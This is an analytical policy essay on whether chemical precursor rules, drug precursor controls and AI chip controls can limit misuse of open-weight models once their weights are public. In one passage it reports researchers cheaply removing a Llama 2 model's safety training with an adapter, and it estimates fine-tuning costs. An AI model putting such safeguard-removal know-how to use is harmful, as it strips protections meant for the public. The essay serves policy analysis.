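The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 member countries. It bans chemical weapons and sorts certain toxic chemicals and precursors into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how widely they are used for peaceful purposes.

Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention contains nerve agents and other weapons, along with close precursors that have almost no peaceful use. A country may keep small amounts for research, medicine or protection against chemical attack. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and members may not trade them with countries outside the treaty. Industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk, so members may sell them to countries outside the treaty if the buyer's government certifies what they are for. Factories above certain sizes must declare what they make, and international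 inspectors can visit them.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical that appears on no schedule still counts as a chemical weapon if someone makes or holds it for a forbidden purpose. This avoids the problem ATF had with unfinished receivers, because a producer cannot escape the ban by changing a molecule slightly. The new molecule would still escape routine inspection until the treaty's members added it to a schedule. In 2019 they added a group of nerve agents, including one that attackers had used in Salisbury, England, in 2018.

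The treaty binds governments and mostly concerns factories and international trade. The European Union's Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, deals with ordinary shops and websites. It covers chemicals that people can use to make explosives, and many of these chemicals are also in household and garden products.

The regulation bars businesses from selling certain precursors to the general public above a set concentration. A member country may license individuals to buy some of them at somewhat higher concentrations. Before granting a license, officials consider why the applicant needs the chemical, whether an alternative would work, how it will be stored and whether the applicant has a criminal record. Professional buyers don't need a license, but the seller must check their identity and line of business and keep a record.

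Other precursors remain on open sale, but sellers must watch for suspicious purchases. The regulation's warning signs include a customer who cannot explain what a chemical is for, wants an unusual combination or insists on paying a large sum in cash. Sellers and online marketplaces must report such transactions to the authorities within 24 hours, including any they refused. As with DNA orders, a report can alert them to someone who would otherwise try another seller.

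### The US program that lapsed

The United States concentrated on guarding the places that hold dangerous chemicals. In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) created the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS). GAO's *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by Congress's auditors, describes how the program worked. It listed more than 300 chemicals, and facilities that held enough of any of them had to report it. DHS used the reports to identify the sites most attractive to terrorists. By 2023 it had designated about 3,200 of the country's roughly 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk. Each high-risk facility wrote a plan to meet 18 security standards, and inspectors were supposed to visit every two years.

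Congress let the program's legal authority expire on July 28, 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, but an objection in the Senate just before the summer recess blocked debate on the bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023).

Congress had not revived it when GAO reported three years later. Owners of high-risk sites now decide how much security they need. CISA, DHS's cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, offers voluntary help but has stopped most on-site assessments. It had only 52 people working on chemical security in September 2025, down from 214 a year earlier.

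Companies told GAO that they most missed the vetting of staff and visitors. CISA had been checking about 500,000 people against the government's terrorist watchlist, which companies cannot search themselves. DHS says the checks identified 13 people on the list, though being listed does not prove that a person planned anything. The vetting cost only about $500,000 a year, or roughly $300,000 per match over its eight years, and may have discouraged others from applying. GAO recommended a voluntary version, but DHS refused, citing privacy, legal and resource concerns.

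CISA never assessed how the program's end affected security, and GAO found the old inspection data too unreliable to use. The evidence on whether restricting chemicals works is much better for illegal drugs.

### The methamphetamine shortage of 1995

Illegal methamphetamine producers relied on ephedrine and later on a close relative, pseudoephedrine, both ingredients in medicines. They could not easily make either chemical because the process requires a large industrial plant. *Parental Substance Use and Foster Care* (Cunningham and Finlay, 2012) notes that nine factories still made most of the world's supply in 2004.

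A 1988 federal law regulated bulk sales of these chemicals but exempted tablets, so traffickers bought tablets from wholesalers and mail-order companies. Between May and December 1995, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) seized more than 25 metric tons of the two chemicals from three of these companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. A 1993 law that took effect that August extended federal controls to products in which ephedrine was the only active medicinal ingredient.

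In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) measured the effects in California by combining DEA records on the drug's price and purity with hospital and treatment admissions, crime and arrest reports, and drug tests of people under arrest.

| Measure | Change during the shortage | Back near its earlier level |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Within 18 months |
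| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell 50% | Within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell 35% | Within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% | Within 18 months |
| Methamphetamine use among arrestees | Fell 55% | – |
| Property and violent crime | No evidence of a substantial fall | – |

These are very large effects for a drug policy, and they outlasted the rise in price. Hospital admissions were still climbing back to their earlier level more than a year after the price had returned to normal. The lasting benefit may also have been somewhat greater than it appears, because methamphetamine use had been rising before the shortage. Use could have been back at its old level 18 months later and still have been lower than it would have been without the shortage.

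Many police agencies blamed the drug for thefts and violence, but neither clearly fell when use dropped by about half. This suggests that the drug was causing less crime than the agencies thought, or that the heaviest users found ways to keep buying it.

Cunningham and Finlay confirmed the price increase with national data but found that it lasted about six months instead of four. They suggest that producers in California, the most developed market, may have adapted faster. Heroin and cocaine prices did not move the same way, so a general change in drug enforcement is an unlikely explanation. The effects of the seizures and the new law are harder to separate. Cunningham and Finlay attribute the shortage to the law and date the unusual prices from September, the month after it took effect, but the DEA had been seizing shipments since May.

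Shostack's *It's hard to change a market* quotes Dobkin and Nicosia's conclusion that the success was "the result of a highly concentrated input supply market". They doubted that governments could repeat it with cocaine or heroin, whose sources are less centralized.

### Why the effect wore off

The new controls left most pseudoephedrine tablets unregulated, and methamphetamine producers switched to them. Ephedrine was the source material in 79 percent of the methamphetamine labs seized in 1994, and pseudoephedrine in only 2 percent. By 1996 pseudoephedrine was the main precursor in almost half of seized labs. The switch had begun before the law took effect. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Drug Makers Buying Up Sinus Pills From Stores* reported that one family with three shops sold drug producers about $5 million worth of pseudoephedrine tablets between August 1994 and June 1995.

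A 1996 law extended the controls to most pseudoephedrine products, starting in late 1997. Prices rose less than in 1995 but stayed high for about a year, which suggests that restricting an obvious substitute makes a control effective for longer. But the law exempted tablets in blister packs, and producers turned to ordinary cold medicines.

Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted retail sales of these medicines. Most made customers show identification and limited how much they could buy, and pharmacies had to keep the products behind the counter or locked up. Because the states acted at different times, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, could compare those that had already acted with those that had not. This design is stronger than a study of one national shock, where other events at the same time might have affected the results.

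They estimated that the laws cut the number of labs by 36 percent and domestic production by about 25 percent. But they found no increase in the drug's price after adjusting for quality, and no change in drug arrests or in positive tests at workplaces and hospitals. Users were apparently getting methamphetamine from elsewhere, and imports from Mexico rose at about the same time. The laws still had some benefit, because home labs are a fire and pollution hazard, but they did not reduce drug use. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker similarly found that prices did not change after Mississippi required a prescription for these medicines.

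D'Este, an economist at the University of Warwick, concludes that the retail restrictions did reduce crime, and estimates that a 10 percent fall in the number of labs reduced it by 2 to 3 percent. This is compatible with the finding on drug use if the labs themselves attracted crime, but it casts doubt on the claim that precursor controls have no effect on crime.

Even the reduction in labs was partly temporary. In 2013 GAO found that the number of labs and dump sites police discovered had fallen until 2007 and then risen, as producers found new ways to buy the medicines and began using a smaller-scale method. Mexican suppliers also took over much of the market. Between 2007 and 2015, the price of a pure gram fell from $152 to $66 and average purity rose from 56 to 92 percent, according to DEA figures in *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization*. Wagner (2025), a public health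 researcher who testified to the US Sentencing Commission, put current purity above 90 percent, about what it was before the 1995 shortage.

A control can also change who supplies a market. Small producers had made most of the methamphetamine in the Czech Republic. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found no clear reduction in the trade there after precursor restrictions, but it did find more involvement by organized crime and foreign nationals. Small producers are the easiest to stop, and larger groups can take over their customers.

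### A lone attacker is not a market

The drug market adapted quickly because many producers were looking for alternatives, and one success could supply thousands of customers. Suppose each producer has a 5 percent chance of finding a new source in any month. If 100 producers search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds in the first month is over 99 percent. A person working alone has only a 46 percent chance of finding a source within a year.

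The invented figures exaggerate the contrast, but they show why a control that failed within months against a drug market might delay a lone attacker for much longer. A lone attacker usually has less money and skill than a trafficking organization and no experienced colleagues to ask. While they look for materials, they may also lose interest, or a relative or the police may notice them.

Other differences favor the attacker. A drug producer needs a steady supply and risks discovery with every purchase, while an attacker may need to buy only once. The attacker can also copy a method someone else has found, which removes most of the disadvantage of searching alone. An AI model that was good at suggesting legal substitutes or less careful suppliers could help in the same way, although the attacker would still have to obtain the material and use it successfully.

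A patient individual can set up a plausible reason to buy precursor chemicals. Anders Behring Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, did so by registering a farming business, and used the chemicals in the bomb that killed eight of them. Norwegian customs had passed Breivik's name to the security service months before the attack because of a purchase from a foreign online shop, but the service did not follow it up.

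Attacks like this are too rare for a study like Dobkin and Nicosia's. A country might have none in the five years before a new law and one in the five years after, which would be almost no evidence of whether the law worked. The drug studies are good evidence that people find alternatives, but they give no reliable estimate of how long one person would take to find one. They also provide little evidence about someone who gives up on explosives and uses a car or a knife, which would usually cause fewer deaths.

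### What AI developers assume about materials

AI developers assessing risk have to judge how much an attacker could do with a model's advice. In a June 2025 article on biology, OpenAI wrote that access to laboratories and sensitive materials was still a barrier but not an absolute one. Under its Preparedness Framework, published that April, a model needs extra safeguards if it could meaningfully help a novice with a basic technical background create a known biological or chemical threat. This threshold does not specify how hard the materials are to get.

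Anthropic's 2025 policy listed obtaining a weapon among the things a model might help someone do. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 that May, the company gave participants up to two days to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed stronger protections, so it applied them as a precaution. The decision was reasonable, but the test did not show whether the plans would work, because no participant had to persuade a real company to sell them anything.

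OpenAI also studied what might happen if someone retrained its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at biology. In August 2025 it reported that the retrained model still performed worse than o3, one of its closed models. The tests mainly measured knowledge and problem-solving, so they could not show how much protection physical barriers would provide if a later open model did much better.

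The companies plainly do not think those barriers are enough to keep dangerous materials out of reach, since their leaders signed the June 2026 letter asking for mandatory DNA screening.

A developer that has published a model's weights cannot strengthen the safeguards on downloaded copies if a material later becomes easier to get. A developer that relied on a material control when it decided to publish was therefore also relying on that control to last as long as the copies do. The 1995 shortage ended within 18 months, and CFATS expired after 16 years because the Senate did not vote in time.

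## Controlling the computing power that AI models need

Someone who has downloaded a model's weights may never order DNA or buy a restricted chemical, but they need a computer to run the model. Large models run mainly on specialized processors, usually called AI chips or GPUs, which do many multiplications at once. Nvidia, a US company, designs most of them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print their finest circuits.

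In theory, computing power is a better chokepoint than any gun part. Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues made the standard case for controlling it in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Large collections of chips are easy to detect because they fill buildings and use as much electricity as a town. A chip, unlike a file, is in only one place at a time, so a government can keep people from getting one. Officials can also count chips and calculate what they can do, and very few companies supply them.

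Most of this argument is about chips in large quantities, and the paper recommended against controlling small-scale computing. Once a model's weights are public, people can train a more capable successor, alter the released model, or run it as it is. These uses require such different amounts of computing power that a control that works well on one can have no effect on another.

### The arithmetic for a trillion-parameter model

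Running a model requires enough memory to hold its weights, also called parameters. Developers often store each one in 4 bits, or half a byte, so a trillion parameters take up about 500 gigabytes (GB). Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, has 80 GB of memory. A standard server has eight H100s, with 640 GB in total, so a trillion-parameter model would leave about 140 GB for the text it is working on.

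Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, is a real model with these dimensions. Moonshot AI's paper *Kimi K2* lists 1 trillion parameters in total, of which only 32 billion are active. The model consists of many sections, called experts, and each token (a word or part of a word) passes through only a few of them. The computer must keep every parameter in memory because the next token might need any of them, but it does arithmetic with only about 3 percent at a time.

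During training, the chips perform about two operations per active parameter for each token to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The total is therefore roughly:

operations = 6 × active parameters × tokens

Altering Kimi K2 using 100 million tokens, or about 75 million words, would take about 1.9 × 10^19 operations (6 × 32 billion × 100 million). An H100 can do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is around 40 percent of its advertised maximum. The job would therefore take one chip about 48,000 seconds, or 13 hours.

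Moonshot trained the original model on 15.5 trillion tokens, 155,000 times as many. By the same formula, this took about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 2.1 million hours of chip time. A thousand H100s would have needed 12 weeks.

The 13-hour figure measures the amount of work, but a single H100 couldn't do it because the model doesn't fit on one. Adjusting every parameter commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter in total, which would require 200 chips. People usually avoid this by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. One or two eight-chip servers could then finish the job within a few hours.

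Removing a model's safeguards can take far fewer than 100 million tokens. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish used an adapter to undo the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, using one GPU and spending less than $200. Teaching a model something it doesn't know is harder, but the main difficulty is probably finding good training material, which chip controls don't affect.

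### The same sums for a newer model

Moonshot AI's later model, Kimi K3, is nearly three times as large. *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, again stored at 4 bits. The table compares the two models, assuming that an H100 rents for $3 an hour, within the range of roughly $2 to $4 that cloud companies charged in 2025.

| | Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for the weights | 500 GB | 1,400 GB |
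| 80 GB chips needed to hold them | 7, in practice 8 | At least 18 |
| Altering on 100 million tokens | 13 chip-hours, $40 | 43 chip-hours, $130 |
| Training on 15.5 trillion tokens | 2.1 million chip-hours, $6 million | 6.7 million chip-hours, $20 million |

The training figure for Kimi K3 is only illustrative, because Nvidia lists the size of its training data as undisclosed. The training costs for both models exclude staff, failed experiments and the further training that developers do afterward. Rental prices matter little to the comparison. If chips cost $30 an hour, altering Kimi K3 on 100 million tokens would still cost about $1,300.

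Larger models are harder to run. Kimi K3 does not fit on the server that holds Kimi K2, or even on eight of Nvidia's newer H200 chips, which have 141 GB of memory each. But users soon shrank it. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* stores most of the model's parameters in about 2.5 bits each, so it runs on one server with eight H200s. Compression this heavy usually makes a model somewhat less accurate.

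Smaller models also still exist. Kimi K2.7 Code, a 2026 model for programming, still has 1 trillion parameters with 32 billion active, according to LabIndex's *Kimi K2.7 Code*. KTransformers, one of the programs that can run it, keeps much of a model in a computer's ordinary memory, which is slower but reduces the number of AI chips a person needs.

A South Korean project shows how much computing power training a successor can take. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 688 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active. The developers planned the model to fit 70 days of training on 512 Nvidia B200 chips, or about 860,000 chip-hours. If each chip did 9 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the total would be 2.8 × 10^24 operations, almost the same as the estimate for Kimi K2.

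A government could notice a 512-chip cluster, but it is small by current standards. This one was part of the Korean government's program to develop a national AI model, so the controls were never meant to stop it.

### Export controls

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. President Trump loosened the restrictions in December 2025 by agreeing to H200 sales, which the government now considers case by case. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) concluded that the H200s would help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term but would not change China's plans to replace US chips with its own. Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s in China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), though it made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in its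 latest quarter.

The controls apply to particular countries, so they do little to restrict individuals elsewhere. Someone in Ohio or Lyon can legally buy or rent the chips needed to run Kimi K3 without an export license. But the controls also limit how many chips Chinese companies can get, and those companies make the best open-weight models. The controls may therefore affect how capable the next open models are and how soon they appear.

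Congress may soon tighten the policy by attaching three measures to the annual defense bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. Chow (2026) reported the plan in July in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

The AI Overwatch Act would impose a ban of at least 18 months on sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track chips after exporting them.

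Lawmakers and advocates told Reuters that a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had made Congress more likely to tighten China's access to chips (*Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026). On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, supported measures to do so for the first time (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026). His was the last approval the sponsors needed to add the measures to the defense bill, which Congress had not yet passed. In 2025, the defense bill included a similar measure, but legislators removed it after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

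### Smuggled chips and Chinese chips

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is as many chips as in almost 900 clusters the size of the Korean one.

The estimate is very uncertain because researchers have to guess how much smuggling has gone undetected. Indictments and news investigations have revealed more than ten schemes, which set a minimum. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a Georgetown University research center, told Tavenner that it makes a big difference whether the hidden share is 50 percent or 90 percent. For the same number of detected chips, a hidden share of 90 percent would imply five times as much total smuggling as a share of 50 percent.

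The Center for a New American Security has estimated that smuggled chips provide up to 30 percent of China's capacity for running AI models and up to 40 percent of its capacity for training them. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* cites these figures to argue for location checks, which GeoComply sells. Both figures are upper limits, so the usual share may be lower.

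The way companies make and sell chips helps smugglers. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them can divert it. Most AI chips are made abroad and never enter the United States, so US police have few chances to intercept them. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* mentions a market vendor who was arranging a shipment worth over $100 million in Shenzhen, and a scheme that sent Russia $300 million worth of chips through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

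Huang once said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", as quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, he acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

China can also make its own chips, which would remove the need to smuggle them. However, Chinese factories cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, so they struggle to make the best chips in large numbers. Tang and Tran found that Chinese companies were still short of computing power for training frontier models.

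This shortage limits training AI models more than running them. A few hundred Huawei chips can serve a released model to many users, even if China cannot yet make enough of them to match the largest US training clusters.

### Checking where a chip is

The US Commerce Department often does not know where a chip goes after its first export. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify that chips have not gone to forbidden destinations. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three options: inspections of facilities, statements from companies about where their chips are, and signals from the chips.

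Feldgoise and CSET colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen assessed whether five kinds of check were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and ping-based verification, which times signals, passed. Mailing chips in, inspecting them by video, using inventory software and locating them by satellite or network connections all failed on security, and some had other faults too.

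Ping-based verification estimates how far away a chip could be by timing its reply to a message from a trusted server. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its message must come from within 1,500 kilometers. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key, because otherwise another computer near the server could answer for it.

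The CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios and found none in which physical inspections caught more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. They still recommended inspections as a supplement. If a chip stops responding to pings, for example, an inspector may need to find out whether somebody smuggled it or disconnected it.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, says Nvidia's staff privately told him that they could do it, though he has an interest in saying so and has nothing in writing. But Nvidia announced at the end of November that it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government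 audits. That makes it hard to believe the industry's claim that the requirements may be infeasible.

The legal wording may be a greater obstacle than the technology. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, reviewed the version that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism, and only "to the maximum extent practicable". Audits can count as a mechanism, but they need only be "periodic". Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, points out that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence. The objection is sound, although the department could make its audits unannounced.

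The June text, an amendment by Representative Huizenga (2026), is also cautious. It begins with an assessment of possible mechanisms and asks the department to develop incentives for the industry to adopt them. Avellar and her coauthors write in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that several kinds of verification could be in place within about a year.

Even a perfect location check would not show what a chip is doing. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server, which might be running ordinary services for a US company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A chip that turns up in Shenzhen is still useful evidence, so the article goes too far in concluding that tracking is not worth pursuing. But the check would find nothing wrong if someone altered an open model on lawfully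 owned chips in an approved country.

### Identity checks and reporting thresholds

Renting chips is a simpler way to avoid export controls than smuggling them. A Chinese company can use chips in a Malaysian data center over the internet without any hardware entering China. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict this kind of remote access.

A broader approach is to make cloud companies verify who their customers are, as banks do. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could be used for malicious hacking. It had not finished the rule when the Biden administration left office a year later.

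Identity checks would give investigators a record to search after a crime, much as gun dealers' records do, but they are less likely to prevent one. A DNA provider can compare an order with a list of dangerous sequences, but a cloud company usually sees only that a customer has rented eight chips for an afternoon. Thousands of honest customers do the same to adapt a model to their legal documents or medical notes. To distinguish a dangerous customer from an honest one, the company would have to examine their data, which many customers would refuse to allow. A customer with something to hide could also rent from a company in another country or buy the chips.

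Governments use reporting thresholds to identify the largest training runs. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required US developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, uses the same threshold to determine which developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, above which a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" and its developer must notify the European Commission.

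Several strong open models probably fall below all of these thresholds. Training Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10^24 operations. To make its successor, Moonshot trained it on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), which brings the total to about 6 × 10^24. Kimi K3 would pass the European threshold if Moonshot trained it on more than 16 trillion tokens, which seems likely for a model of that size. It would need 160 trillion to pass California's.

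The thresholds have almost no effect on people who alter a released model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For Kimi K2, a third is about 10^24 operations, and training it further on 100 million tokens uses about one fifty-thousandth of that.

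Lowering the threshold would not solve this. A limit of 10^19 operations would catch that job, but it would also cover any job that ran on a single H100 for seven hours. Officials would receive reports from university students and small companies all over the world, with no obvious way to tell which jobs were dangerous.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Open models are only a few months behind closed ones, though the figure depends on what researchers measure. Compute controls therefore matter more for released weights than they would if open models were always far behind.

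Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, found an average gap of four months on its general index of ability between January and May 2026. Its October 2025 analysis had put the gap at three months.

The gap may be slightly larger for hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap of four to seven months for two leading open models, compared with six to ten through most of 2025, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

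Public benchmarks probably overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models?* examined results from 17 tests and found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions, deliberately or by accident. All of these comparisons leave out models that companies have not released, so they understate how far ahead the leading laboratories are.

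In the period these studies cover, then, someone who wanted a dangerous ability that the best closed models had just gained would typically have waited three to ten months for an open model to match it. The wait has been longer in the past. According to SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up*, no open model caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the early ChatGPT, until July 2024, but DeepSeek matched GPT-4o within about seven months of GPT-4o's release.

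Open models of this quality usually need a server. Home computers need smaller models, since a top gaming card with 32 GB of memory can hold at most 64 billion parameters at 4 bits each. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best models that fit on such a card matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Later gains in the largest models may not reach home computers as quickly, but in *Open-weight models* Epoch AI treats this spread as a continuing trend to measure.

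Gaming cards are consumer products, like 3D printers. Stores have sold huge numbers of them to people who mostly use them for games, and a government that tried to license the cards would face the same practical problem as one that tried to license every printer.

### Do better methods make chips less important?

Critics of compute governance argue that developers keep finding ways to do more with fewer chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says that better algorithms, weak enforcement and a growing gray market have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint. It recommends that governments assume people will get around any single control.

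There is good evidence that methods improve quickly. In a 2024 study of language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.3 × 10^25 in two years and 1.6 × 10^24 in four. A fixed threshold would therefore eventually miss models as capable as those legislators meant it to cover.

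But the companies with the most chips can use the better methods too. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argued in a 2023 paper on computing efficiency that an improvement lets more people reach an existing level of ability and lets the leaders go beyond it. If every company becomes twice as efficient, one with a hundred times as many chips as its rivals still has a hundred times as much effective computing.

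Whether this answers the critics depends on the harm. Controls on chips can help a country keep its military AI ahead of a rival's for years. But someone planning a biological attack needs only a model that is good enough. Once an open model reaches that level, a better one in a California laboratory makes little difference, except to the extent that people use it for defense.

For harms of the second kind, compute controls can gain time, as the 1995 restrictions on ephedrine did. If controls delayed the next generation of open models by a year, companies could use the year to repair software, and governments could make every DNA supplier screen its orders. Nobody has a good estimate of the actual delay. The open models' gap of a few months reflects export controls, differences in money and skill, and how much developers learn from each other. The studies do not separate their effects.

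### Which uses the controls can still affect

Chip controls affect the training of a more capable successor more than any other use. The largest training runs need expensive clusters that few companies can build and that officials can find. Controls can delay the strongest successors and make them more expensive, but they will not prevent every successor, given what the Korean developers planned with 512 chips and how many chips smugglers move. They also leave regulators with only a few companies to deal with.

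Controls on computing power have almost no chance of preventing people from altering a released model. The work takes too little computing and looks too much like ordinary business. It also has to be done only once, because the person who removes a model's safeguards can publish the altered weights for everyone else.

The number of chips needed to run a model depends on how much someone wants it to do. A single user needs one server at most. If an eight-chip server can support 100 AI agents at once, a criminal group that wanted 10,000 agents looking for victims around the clock would need 800 chips. Renting them at $3 an hour each would cost about $58,000 a day. A cloud company might notice such a customer, and export controls might make the chips harder to get. Controls on computing power can limit some mass uses of an open model, but they offer little protection when a single answer is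 enough to cause the harm.

When controls on computing power work on a successor model, they do so before its release, while the developer still needs a large cluster and has the only copy of the weights.

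## Arguments for and against relying on chokepoints once weights are public

Even if controls on DNA, chemicals and chips work fairly well, some people will still be able to misuse a downloaded model, and researchers disagree about how to deal with this. Some would protect likely targets better, such as hospital computers and bank accounts, and accept that capable models will spread. Others think those defenses will arrive too late or cover too little, and that developers should therefore never publish the most dangerous models.

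### Defending where the harm happens

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued for defenses at the point of harm in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They note that a request to a model often doesn't reveal how the output will be used. A marketing department might ask for a persuasive email, and so might someone running a phishing campaign to trick people into revealing their passwords. The harm comes from how the attacker combines the email with personal details from social media and stolen logins, none of which appear in the request. If the developer trains the model to refuse, marketers lose a useful tool, and the attacker can still get the email written elsewhere.

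Narayanan and Kapoor would improve email filters, browser warnings and staff training, because these work whether a person or an AI model wrote the message. For biological weapons, they would concentrate on the points where an attacker has to obtain materials.

"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, rejects "nonproliferation", its term for limiting who can get powerful AI, which includes bans on open weights. Many organizations already know how to build these models, and training keeps getting cheaper, so governments would have to watch more and more people. The paper also warns that a country that has relied on keeping a model private may have no other defense ready if the weights leak.

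In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan write that nonproliferation is brittle because it "relies on a single chokepoint". They object to relying on one control and to placing it on the model, so it is consistent for them to also want governments to screen DNA orders and track dangerous materials, which are chokepoints too. But their plan for biology can work only as well as the screening does, and US policy still doesn't require every supplier to screen orders.

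Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks and say it must become central. They say governments have neglected it because it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict an AI company with one order. Someone who agrees with their diagnosis but expects Congress to stay slow could reasonably prefer a cruder measure that the government can carry out.

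### Using the delay before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, gives temporary limits a larger role. She points out that training the best model keeps getting more expensive, while matching any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper. Chip controls can therefore limit who competes at the frontier, but they cannot keep a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, out of reach for long.

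Toner imagines a nuclear bomb that needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would begin by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Real nuclear weapons have not become easier to make in this way, but gun receivers have, now that a consumer printer can do a factory's work. In this respect, printed guns are a better comparison for AI than nuclear weapons are, although writers on both sides mention nuclear weapons more often.

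Toner calls the time between when an ability first appears and when it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". Governments and companies could use it to train infrastructure operators, build the best models into security software, improve disease detection and stockpile protective equipment. Delaying open releases would lengthen the buffer, as would better forecasts of what models will soon be able to do.

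The buffer between a capability's appearance in closed models and its arrival in open ones may be too short to set up many of these chokepoints. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by roughly three to ten months, depending on the test. A software company can fix a bug in that time, but governments rarely change a whole industry so quickly. The White House took 18 months just to replace its DNA screening framework. Forecasts help somewhat by giving governments earlier warning. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens, but if so, governments have already used up well over a year of it.

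Toner admits the strategy could fail. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking, or several threats might arrive at once.

### Restricting the release itself

In 2023, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some models would soon be too risky to publish, at least at first. They suggested other ways to get many of the benefits of openness, such as giving outside researchers access to a model without publishing its weights.

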